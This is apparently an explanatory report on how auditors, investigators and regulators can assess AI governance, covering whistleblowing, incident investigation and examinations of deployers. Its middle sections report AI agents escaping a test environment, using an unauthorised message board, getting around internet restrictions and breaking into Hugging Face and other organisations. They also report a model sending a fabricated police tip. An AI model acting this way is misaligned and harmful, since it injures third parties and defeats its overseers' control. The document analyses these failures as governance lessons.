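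Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce this one. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their plans for AI remain unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 could either strengthen or weaken the position of staff in California. It includes whistleblower protections (Mondaq, *Congress Takes Aim At AI*), but it would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The final wording would determine whether SB 53's protections for staff survive.

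### What company policies add

A company can promise more than the law requires. Anthropic's policy lets staff report any breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy, without having to show that 50 people might be hurt. Its board also hears about unsubstantiated reports, which matters because a careless or biased investigator could dismiss a correct report. In October 2024, OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy that prohibits retaliation and offers an anonymous hotline.

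If a company punishes an employee for reporting a breach of a voluntary policy, she may have no claim in court unless whistleblower law also covers her report. A company's record can also fall short of its policy, as the AI Safety Index's reviewers found at OpenAI, so an auditor should ask for case records as well as the policy.

### What an auditor can count

An auditor with access to those records can start with the time taken to close a report, but this figure is as easy to flatter as the closure rate. Suppose staff make 50 reports in a year. The company closes 40 minor ones in five days each and leaves 10 serious ones open for 200 days so far. Its average time to closure is five days, because the open cases don't count. If the auditor includes their age, the average becomes

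(40 × 5 + 10 × 200) ÷ 50 = 44 days,

and it will keep rising until the company deals with them.

The share of reports that reach the board means little on its own, because the rest might be about minor problems. The auditor could take 20 reports that stayed below board level, hide the original decisions, and ask an independent expert to sort them again. If the expert would have sent five of them to the board, the company needs a different person to sort reports or a clearer rule for sorting them.

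Retaliation claims are the hardest to interpret because frightened employees may not make them. The auditor can instead check what happened to people who reported under their own names. Suppose six of 20 left within a year, compared with 10% of their colleagues. At that rate, two departures would be expected, and chance would produce six or more only about 1% of the time. Some may have left out of frustration rather than because of retaliation, so the auditor would need to interview them and read their exit agreements. This comparison can't include anonymous reporters, because the company shouldn't know who they are.

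With the board's permission, the auditor could also submit a realistic but invented concern and see who responds, how quickly, and whether the concern reaches the risk committee. This would test whether the channel works, but not whether employees trust it enough to use it.

None of these counts includes problems that staff didn't report, and a closed case doesn't show that the report prevented harm. The same limits will apply to the annual summaries of covered employees' reports that California's Attorney General must produce from January 2027. If the first summary contains only a few reports, developers may have been careful, or their staff may have doubted that the state would keep their names secret.

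## What incident investigations show about structure and culture

After an accident, investigators can read old messages and question the people who sent them, which can uncover warnings that never appeared in a log of staff reports. They can also show in detail how a particular decision came about. But most investigations follow failures, and investigators know the outcome before they start.

### Reconstructing a decision

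Suppose the developer that tested its filter only in English launches its model on 1 June, and in August someone uses it to attack a hospital. Investigators would start with test results, messages and meeting notes from before the attack, because people's memories change once they know the outcome. For each decision, they would work out what each person knew, what else that person could have done, and whose permission the alternative would have required.

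The chief executive's file for 30 May would matter most. If it contains the head of safety's objection, he knowingly accepted the risk. If the objection never reached him, the company needs a better way of getting bad news to its chief executive, which replacing him wouldn't provide. Investigators would also ask whether 30 May was unusual, because if he had overruled her before most launches, the decision reflects the company's habits more than one bad judgement.

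Knowing the outcome of an incident distorts its investigation. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events and told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred. They considered that outcome more likely than people who hadn't been told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know what had happened.

Suppose a developer's on-call staff receive 200 equally worrying alerts in a year, and only one comes before a break-in. An investigator who reads that one alert will wonder how anyone could have ignored it, although staff who ignored all 200 were right 199 times. Their policy may still have been a bad one. If each pause costs $20,000 and the break-in costs $10 million, pausing for every alert would have cost

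200 × $20,000 = $4 million,

which is less than half the cost of the break-in. The figures are invented, but investigators should judge the rule for handling alerts by this kind of comparison, using what staff could have known at the time.

Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by mixing the file on a failed launch with files from uneventful launches and giving them all to reviewers who don't know the outcomes. If the reviewers can't tell which launch failed, the fault probably lies in the company's normal practice.

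### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after it lifted off on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had recommended against launching because of the cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation.

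In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, rather than breaking them to keep to the schedule. Engineers first found damage to the seals after a flight in 1981. The design allowed for no damage, but the shuttle had landed safely, so they studied the problem and judged the risk acceptable. When later flights caused more damage, they judged that acceptable too. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to treat a warning sign as normal because nothing terrible has followed it.

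Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", meaning that the way an organisation divides its work can hide information from the people who need it, even if nobody intends to. Each level of NASA received a shorter summary than the level below it, and doubts tended to be lost as reports moved up.

The presidential commission on the Challenger accident showed why investigators should also study cases where nothing went wrong. Among flights with damaged seals, the damage had no clear relationship to temperature. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer.

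A developer could check for normalised deviance by writing down its limits before each test and counting how often it relaxes a limit after a model exceeds it. A survey probably wouldn't reveal the problem, just as the survey at Snorre A didn't.

### Boeing's managers and its staff

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress required the US Federal Aviation Administration to convene an expert panel on the company's safety processes and culture. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, drew on staff surveys and conducted more than 250 interviews. Its February 2024 report described a "disconnect" between senior management and other staff on safety culture.

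Boeing had a formal safety management system, but its procedures didn't ensure that all employees understood their part in it, and staff doubted that the reporting channels would protect them. Boeing had reorganised the unit of its employees who check aircraft on the regulator's behalf, so that managers had fewer chances to interfere. The panel found that managers could still retaliate through pay and through layoff rankings, which an organisation chart would not show.

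The panel did not investigate a particular accident. Its members knew about the earlier crashes, but it began work before January 2024, when a section of a 737 MAX's fuselage blew out during an Alaska Airlines flight. Its method would suit AI developers well because it compared managers' accounts with those of many staff. No frontier developer appears to have faced an outside review of its culture on that scale.

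### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman for failing to be "consistently candid in his communications", according to a 2024 article in The Verge. The board didn't need anyone's permission, because it ran the non-profit that controlled the company. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

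The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the events. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The summary also stated that the board had acted within its authority but had not warned the company's main stakeholders, carried out a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI did not publish the full review, and The Verge reported that it did little to reassure staff.

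If the summary is right, the crisis is weak evidence about how OpenAI treated safety warnings. It is much better evidence about authority, because the directors had full legal power to remove the chief executive but could not make the decision last. The employees' threat doesn't show that the board was wrong, since many employees expected to sell shares soon and the dismissal put that sale at risk.

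A board might find it easier to delay a release than to dismiss a popular chief executive, because staff wouldn't have to choose sides. It would still need to get the test results first, hear the chief executive's reply and decide how to explain the delay to staff and investors.

OpenAI still faced pressure from launch dates under its new board. In 2024, an unnamed company representative admitted that it had squeezed the safety review of GPT-4o into one week, although a spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners.

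### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could find security flaws, agents running on those models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report and the company's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describe what people at OpenAI knew and did.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
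|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | On-call staff investigate an alert, link it to a security test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have compromised an internal system, and take it offline. The leaders responsible for the response don't grasp that the message board exists |
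| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach has affected OpenAI's data |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026). Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI did, although OpenAI's agents had carried it out.

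The first warning came more than six weeks before the breach. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. The decision on 27 June is the most revealing, because staff had connected the activity to a particular test and considered whether to stop it. To judge them fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts they had handled, what reasons they recorded and whether they needed someone else's approval to stop it. It would also help to know who was on duty, since 27 June was a Saturday.

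Structural secrecy fits the published facts better than normalisation of deviance, because one team had seen the message board in May and the leaders responsible for the response in July didn't know about it. Normalisation of deviance would fit if the on-call staff had seen agents behave like this before and had come to consider it harmless. The remedy for structural secrecy is a better way to pass warnings between teams, whereas a company that has grown used to a danger needs to restore its limits. OpenAI may have had both problems.

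It is also unclear who was responsible for the risk. OpenAI has promised to specify which teams must take part in responding to such incidents and to clarify who can pause work, notify victims and approve a restart. This suggests that these roles were unclear in June.

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. Months before the incident, two employees emailed executives to warn that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees told the reporters that no new security measures followed.

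The reporters saw the messages, which are stronger evidence than anyone's memory of a conversation. The messages show that people with authority received a warning and gave priority to a launch date. They don't show that better monitoring would have prevented this attack. A large company probably receives many security warnings, so an investigator would want to know what happened to the others.

### What the outside investigators could check

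OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. The researchers published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. They took no payment, and wrote that OpenAI had made no unmarked redactions that mattered to their conclusions.

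But Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies. Their report therefore can't confirm who knew about the warnings in May or why the test continued in June. Outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI and journalists' sources for those facts.

OpenAI also set the conditions for the investigation. According to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express, the investigators could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they spent six days in total. Cotra said they learned some of the most important things on the last day. The investigators could not examine the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was.

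A fuller investigation would include staff interviews and could take weeks or months, according to METR's recommendations in The Decoder. It would help if the investigators didn't depend on the company for access to the next incident. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their work relies on good relationships with companies, which gives them a reason to be gentle.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the incident. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

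### A new rule for alerts

OpenAI's most important organisational change is that it now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under this rule, staff would have needed a sufficient reason to continue the 27 June test, which kept running because nobody had found a sufficient reason to stop it.

This should make it easier for a junior employee to stop expensive work at night, because she can cite the rule instead of having to prove that an accident is coming. Staff could also learn to declare alerts false just before the half-hour ends. An auditor could check for this by having an independent expert reassess a sample of the dismissed alerts.

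OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but designers who know how an attack happened can build a monitor that would have caught it. Staff received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the test continue, so an earlier alert helps only if staff respond to it differently.

### Medicare and Anthropic's tests

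OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents to the breach. It took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach that involved the government's Medicare portal, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company.

An 84-day delay could reflect slow detection or slow disclosure. If OpenAI discovered the breach on day 80 and told Australia four days later, its monitoring was poor but it was fairly open. If it discovered the breach on day 10, its monitoring was much better, but it stayed silent for 74 days. Companies should therefore publish both the date they found each breach and the date they told the victim.

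On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during security tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Other companies may have begun to search their records because they had learned from OpenAI's case what to look for.

Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures. A misunderstanding with its evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. This can happen when each organisation thinks the other is checking the set-up. The contract should name one person who must confirm the set-up before the test begins, even if the partner does all the technical work.

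In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Despite these costly decisions, Anthropic still had gaps in its monitoring. One of its models had sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July, which went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar. Anthropic therefore did not know about the tip when it made its July and August disclosures.

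### What the decisions to stop prove

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI delayed some of its largest training runs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also delaying the release of Astra. In September, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and other work with tools for its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced this pause to an incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it to the discovery that agents had probed US government websites.

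Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These pauses show that someone at OpenAI can stop valuable work, but not whether the head of safety can do so over the chief executive's objection, because the chief executive may have wanted to stop too. To establish that, an outsider would need a record of who proposed each pause, who opposed it and who made the final decision.

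The effect of outside pressure is also hard to separate from that of new information. In early July, when no outsiders were watching, OpenAI resumed its tests two days after it found a serious compromise. Later that month, under scrutiny from the industry, it shut down the model responsible. Publicity may explain the difference, but by then OpenAI also knew that its agents had attacked another company, which was itself a good reason to stop.

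OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence of internal authority, because the reported reason was a test result rather than an attack on a victim who had already complained. But OpenAI made the decision during a Senate inquiry and after weeks of hostile headlines, when a bad release would have been unusually damaging. If that pressure caused the decision, OpenAI may be less willing to hold back a model once the attention fades. A decision to hold back a model before July 2026, which the company never expected outsiders to hear about, would be better evidence.

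### The practices of NIST, the NSA and CISA

The ten voluntary practices that the three US agencies published on 16 October 2026 address several of these failures. According to National Law Review, they are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision, and they fall into five stages. The right-hand column below lists suggested records that each stage could leave for an auditor.

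| Stage | Practices | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls, and make staff and the organisation ready to respond | Results of drills, and a risk assessment that leaders accepted before work began |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity, and test and protect the monitors | Records of attempts to fool the monitors |
| Respond | Preserve and analyse evidence, and shut down unwanted activity | Time-stamped logs, including the time of the shutdown |
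| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before work resumes | A signed decision that states the remaining risk, and a report on what went wrong |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and inform the public | The dates on which the company learned of the incident and told each group |

The agencies define a control incident as one in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has imposed. They count an event as a near miss only if an incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

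Under these definitions, what OpenAI's team saw in late May looks more like an incident than a near miss, because agents had already got around restrictions on communication and internet access. A company could argue that the actions weren't "significant" because nobody outside the company had been harmed. The definition would be more useful if each company wrote down examples of significant actions before its next test, so that staff didn't have to debate the word while responding to a problem.

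Companies should start or resume work only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This gives the decision to people with enough authority to refuse. But a signature on 7 July would have offered little protection if the leaders who signed hadn't known about the message board. The staff who first noticed a problem should therefore have to confirm that the leaders' briefing describes it correctly.

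The practices also call for severity scores, drills, channels for incoming reports and independent external auditors. Severity scores might have helped on 27 June by setting a level at which on-call staff had to stop the test or wake someone senior, and drills would show whether those people respond when called.

Although the practices are voluntary, lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. NIST also plans to update its wider guidance on responding to incidents, but MeriTalk reports that NIST has set no deadlines. People at the workshop behind those plans stressed that suppliers and their partners need clear responsibilities, which Anthropic's tests showed were lacking.

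### Why these cases cannot rank companies

The cases differ in what they reveal, and each leaves an important question for an investigator.

| Case | Decision | When outsiders learned | Question for an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Directors dismissed the chief executive, who returned within five days | The same day | Could a better-prepared board have prevailed? |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | On-call staff let a test continue | A week after the breach ended | Why did the May warning not reach the right leaders? |
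| Medicare, 2026 | OpenAI chose when to notify Australia | 84 days after the breach | When did OpenAI find out? |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Anthropic later halted external evaluations | 30 July, for tests dating back to April | Who had to check the partner's set-up? |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI shelved a planned release | September, through a newspaper | Who made the decision, and who objected? |

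OpenAI has the largest known number of these incidents, according to Frenkel and colleagues. But the known number depends on how many incidents a company has, how many it notices and how many it discloses. Suppose Company A has 20 incidents, notices 80% of them and discloses every one it notices:

20 × 0.8 × 1 = 16.

Company B has 60 incidents, notices 20% and discloses half of those:

60 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 6.

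A newspaper would report that Company A had almost three times as many incidents as Company B, although Company A had only a third as many. Better monitoring can therefore make a company look worse even when it is becoming safer.

The public record has gaps of this kind. OpenAI did not confirm an earlier incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki site, until Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). According to the TechRadar article, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 accounts between July and October, but its author counts over 80 incidents. He works for a company that sells security, so his count may be too high, and nobody else can easily check which figure is more accurate.

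Even with a complete count of incidents, outsiders would need a rate to compare developers, such as incidents per million hours of agent activity. A developer that runs ten times as many agents as its rival would probably have more incidents even if it controlled them equally well. Every company would also have to use the same definition and report every case. California and the EU require reports of some serious incidents, but Suhas Subramanyam, a member of Congress who wants mandatory reporting, complained after the Hugging Face attack that reporting such episodes was still voluntary.

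## What regulators find when they examine deployers

People harmed by a deployer's AI system may never find out, unlike Hugging Face, which noticed that someone had broken into its systems. If an insurer's model wrongly rejects one injury claim in 50, each of those claimants sees only their own refusal and can't tell whether it was a mistake or whether a model was involved. A regulator who can demand the records of every claim has a much better chance of finding the pattern.

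An insurer that buys a model usually can't retrain it or inspect its training data, but it can choose where to use the model, who checks the results and when to switch it off. To do this responsibly, it needs an inventory of its AI systems and a named owner for each. The people who oversee a system need training, enough time and the power to override it. The contract should give the insurer access to the vendor's test results and advance notice of updates, because results for one version may not apply to the next. Claimants need a way to complain to someone who can change the decision.

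The inventory of AI systems comes first, since nobody can be responsible for a system the company doesn't know it has. It is also easy to get wrong. If an insurer compiled its list from purchase orders, it would miss the free chatbot that a claims handler pastes medical reports into, and the AI feature that a supplier adds to software the insurer already uses.

### Article 26 of the EU's AI Act

Article 26 makes some of this compulsory for deployers of high-risk systems. They must assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell employees before using it on them at work. If a deployer has reason to think the system poses a serious risk even when staff follow the instructions, the deployer must stop using it and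 inform the provider and the authorities.

Like the duties of providers, these start in December 2027 for most high-risk uses, so no authority can yet report how well deployers comply.

The requirement for authority goes further than the Act's AI literacy duty, which an employer might meet with a training course. A recruiter who fully understands the hiring tool but needs her manager's permission to reject its ranking doesn't have much authority over it. But Article 26 doesn't specify how much time she should have to review each application, or how anyone would show that she uses that authority.

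The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not the sorting of injury claims. Article 26 also does not require deployers to provide a complaints route. Article 27 partly fills that gap by requiring public bodies, lenders, and life and health insurers to assess how a high-risk system affects people's rights. The assessment must include their arrangements for handling complaints.

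### What American insurance examiners ask

US state regulators already have legal power to inspect insurers' records. Their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), holds that existing insurance law applies whether a human, an algorithm or an outside vendor makes the decision, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*. An insurer therefore can't avoid responsibility by blaming the model's vendor.

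The NAIC has been writing a set of questions for examiners, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. It is optional for regulators and creates no new duties for insurers. The August 2026 draft of NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* has four parts:

- Exhibit A asks for the number of AI systems in each part of the business, and how many models directly affect consumers or have a material financial effect.
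- Exhibit B covers governance, including which role maintains the AI programme, what the board does, how the insurer trains staff, and whether it tracks complaints that its AI systems cause.
- Exhibit C asks about each high-risk model, including its vendor, its known limits, the date of its last test and any action regulators have taken over it.
- Exhibit D asks which kinds of data the models use and where the data come from.

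The insurer sets its own criteria for what counts as high-risk, so it could keep a claims model out of Exhibit C by rating it "moderate". A careful examiner would ask for the insurer's risk assessment and look for models that reject claims but aren't rated high-risk.

The NAIC revised parts of this draft in Version 7.0, which it circulated in November 2026. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes new questions on whether a model's validators are independent of its developers, which changes require new approval, and how the insurer learns of incidents at its vendors. Examiners can still ask how the insurer discovers AI that staff use without permission.

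Other changes weaken the Supplement. The NAIC removed a question about testing for proxies, data such as postcodes that can stand in for race. Insurers may now name a function or team in the governance checklist instead of listing their experts. This is convenient when staff change jobs, but a team can answer an examiner's questions even if no one in it is responsible for the model.

Examiners using version 7.0 request documents to corroborate managers' answers to their questions. An insurer that claims its board reviews AI risk every quarter might have to produce the minutes. However, the Supplement defers to existing examination handbooks on when an answer needs corroboration, and the working group rejected the formal standards of evidence that several commenters had proposed. Two states could therefore accept quite different proof of the same claim.

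The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's autumn meeting. That meeting took place in Dallas on 14–17 November (Dechert, *NAIC Fall Meeting*, 2026), but whether the Supplement was adopted is unconfirmed. It is safest to treat version 7.0 as a nearly final draft.

Twelve states had been piloting earlier versions of the questions since March, according to the NAIC minutes from August. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that some states used the questions in scheduled examinations and others sent them out as a separate questionnaire. Their results may therefore be hard to compare. The NAIC appears not to have published what the states found at particular insurers, and regulators must keep the answers confidential where state law allows.

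In September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published its own examination framework, which lists documents to request and calls for extra scrutiny of agents and third-party tools, according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026). Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reports that the state's proposal would go beyond questions by requiring ongoing testing and a way for insurers to halt unauthorised AI actions.

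### What a 0.1% override rate could mean

Version 7.0 gives examiners three things to consider about human review. The reviewer should have real authority to change or escalate a decision and be qualified to judge the tool's performance. The insurer should be able to show that the review works, using measures such as the override rate (how often reviewers reject the model's recommendation) and the escalation rate (how often they pass a case to someone more senior).

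Suppose the insurer's model makes 100,000 recommendations in a year, and reviewers override 100 of them, all correctly. That is an override rate of 0.1%. If the model made 120 mistakes, the reviewers caught 83% of them, which is fairly good. If it made 2,000, they caught 5%, and the review is mostly a formality.

To find out which is true, the insurer could take a random sample of 1,000 recommendations that reviewers accepted and ask experienced handlers to decide those claims without seeing what the model recommended. If the model made 2,000 mistakes, 1,900 got past the reviewers, so the sample should contain about

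1,000 × 1,900 ÷ 99,900 ≈ 19 mistakes.

If the model made only 120, the sample would probably contain none. Experienced handlers also disagree about difficult claims, so a second handler should review any case where the first disagrees with the model.

As a rule of thumb, even if a random sample of *n* cases contains no mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. Here that is 0.3%, or about 300 missed mistakes in the year, which would mean the reviewers caught only a quarter of all mistakes. A larger sample would narrow the range.

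A simpler check is to calculate how much time reviewers have. Four people who each work 1,600 hours a year have 384,000 minutes for 100,000 recommendations, or less than four minutes each. That may be enough for a claim about a cracked windscreen, but not for one about a disputed back injury. The August draft also includes a question about whether the insurer cut staff when it introduced an AI system. The answer could reveal that twelve people used to do the work of these four.

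| Further data | Suggests real review | Suggests a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each claim | Complex claims take much longer | Every claim takes a few seconds |
| Overrides by reviewer | Most reviewers override sometimes | One reviewer made 90 of the 100 overrides |
| Escalations | Senior staff receive hard cases and change some of them | Nobody escalated anything all year |
| Planted mistakes | Reviewers catch most of them | Reviewers approve most of them |
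| Appeals | Claimants who appeal seldom win | Claimants who appeal usually win |

Appeals can reveal mistakes that reviewers missed, but most people don't appeal. In 2023, patients in the private plans of Medicare, the US health programme for older people, appealed about 12% of refusals to approve treatment in advance and won about 82% of those appeals at least in part, according to the health research group KFF. These figures cover decisions made with and without AI, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Still, an insurer can't assume that the refusals patients didn't appeal were correct.

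An override rate also loses its value once it becomes a target. If the insurer tells reviewers to override 2% of recommendations, they can reach that figure by changing trivial details.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and explains it in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

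The main result of each audit is an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one race or gender category divided by the rate for the category that does best. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is

0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that Local Law 144 imposes no further duty on an employer whose audit finds a disparity, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect, or whether to test the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different results for the same employer.

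For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The study does not show that the roughly 95% of employers without an audit report broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so.

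Of the 391 employers, 18 published an audit. If 5% of the employers used a tool that the law covers, about 20 had to publish one, and about 90% of those complied. If 30% did, about 117 had to publish one, and only about 15% complied. Nobody outside the companies knows which percentage is closer to the truth. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer broke the law or fell outside it.

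Some employers stopped using such tools because of the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, and this would also reduce the number of audits. The published audits may be unrepresentative too. Nearly all the audits Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 has a good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, because publishing that figure could invite a lawsuit, whereas the fine for a first violation is at most $500.

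### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforced the city's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

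The DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found 17 potential cases, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The word "potential" matters because the auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. But since both examined the same companies, the difference must come largely from how carefully each looked and how it interpreted what it found.

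The DCWP relied mostly on complaints, and it received only two in those two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's information line about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached the DCWP. Applicants also can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. A disclosure law most needs to catch employers that don't disclose their use of AI, but the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), notes that the agency had particular trouble finding violations in those cases.

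The DCWP has accepted most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better complaint handling will help, but it won't reveal how many employers the law covers. The city could fix that by requiring any employer that uses software to rank or screen candidates to file a short statement of why the law doesn't apply. The DCWP could then investigate false statements, and these employers could no longer lawfully stay silent.

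### Public agencies

Governments have had trouble listing their own AI systems. State auditors criticised New York City in 2026 for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That could mean agencies have become more honest or are using more AI. An auditor could check by searching a few agencies' software contracts for tools missing from the list.

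Federal agencies have more structure. In April 2025, the White House budget office told each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses. Large agencies also had to set up governance boards. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits, agencies had a year to introduce safeguards, including testing before deployment, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. If a system didn't comply, the agency had to stop using it unless the chief AI officer granted a written waiver.

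This gives one named person the power to stop a system or exempt it from the safeguards, which is clearer than most company policies. But the White House also described chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". An official whose job is to increase the use of AI has a reason to grant waivers, so the number of waivers and the reasons given would be good evidence of whether the safeguards matter.

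The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has compared some of their AI inventories with other records. In December 2023 it reported that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 provided complete information on every use. Some of the others left out required details, such as a project's stage, and two listed systems that weren't AI. In a separate review of the Department of Homeland Security's AI for cybersecurity, the GAO found that one of the two systems in the department's inventory wasn't AI.

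These reports predate the current rules, so they are weak evidence about today's inventories. But they show why a regulator should check a list before accepting it, since agencies made basic errors in documents they knew the public would read. Checking has also become harder because agencies use more AI. The GAO later found that AI uses at 11 agencies nearly doubled from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and their uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282.

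### What surveys add

Surveys cover far more organisations than examiners can visit, but they rely on what people say about their own employers. In a McKinsey survey from July 2024, 28% of respondents whose organisations used AI said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance, and 17% said the board was. Respondents could name more than one leader, so the figures can't be added.

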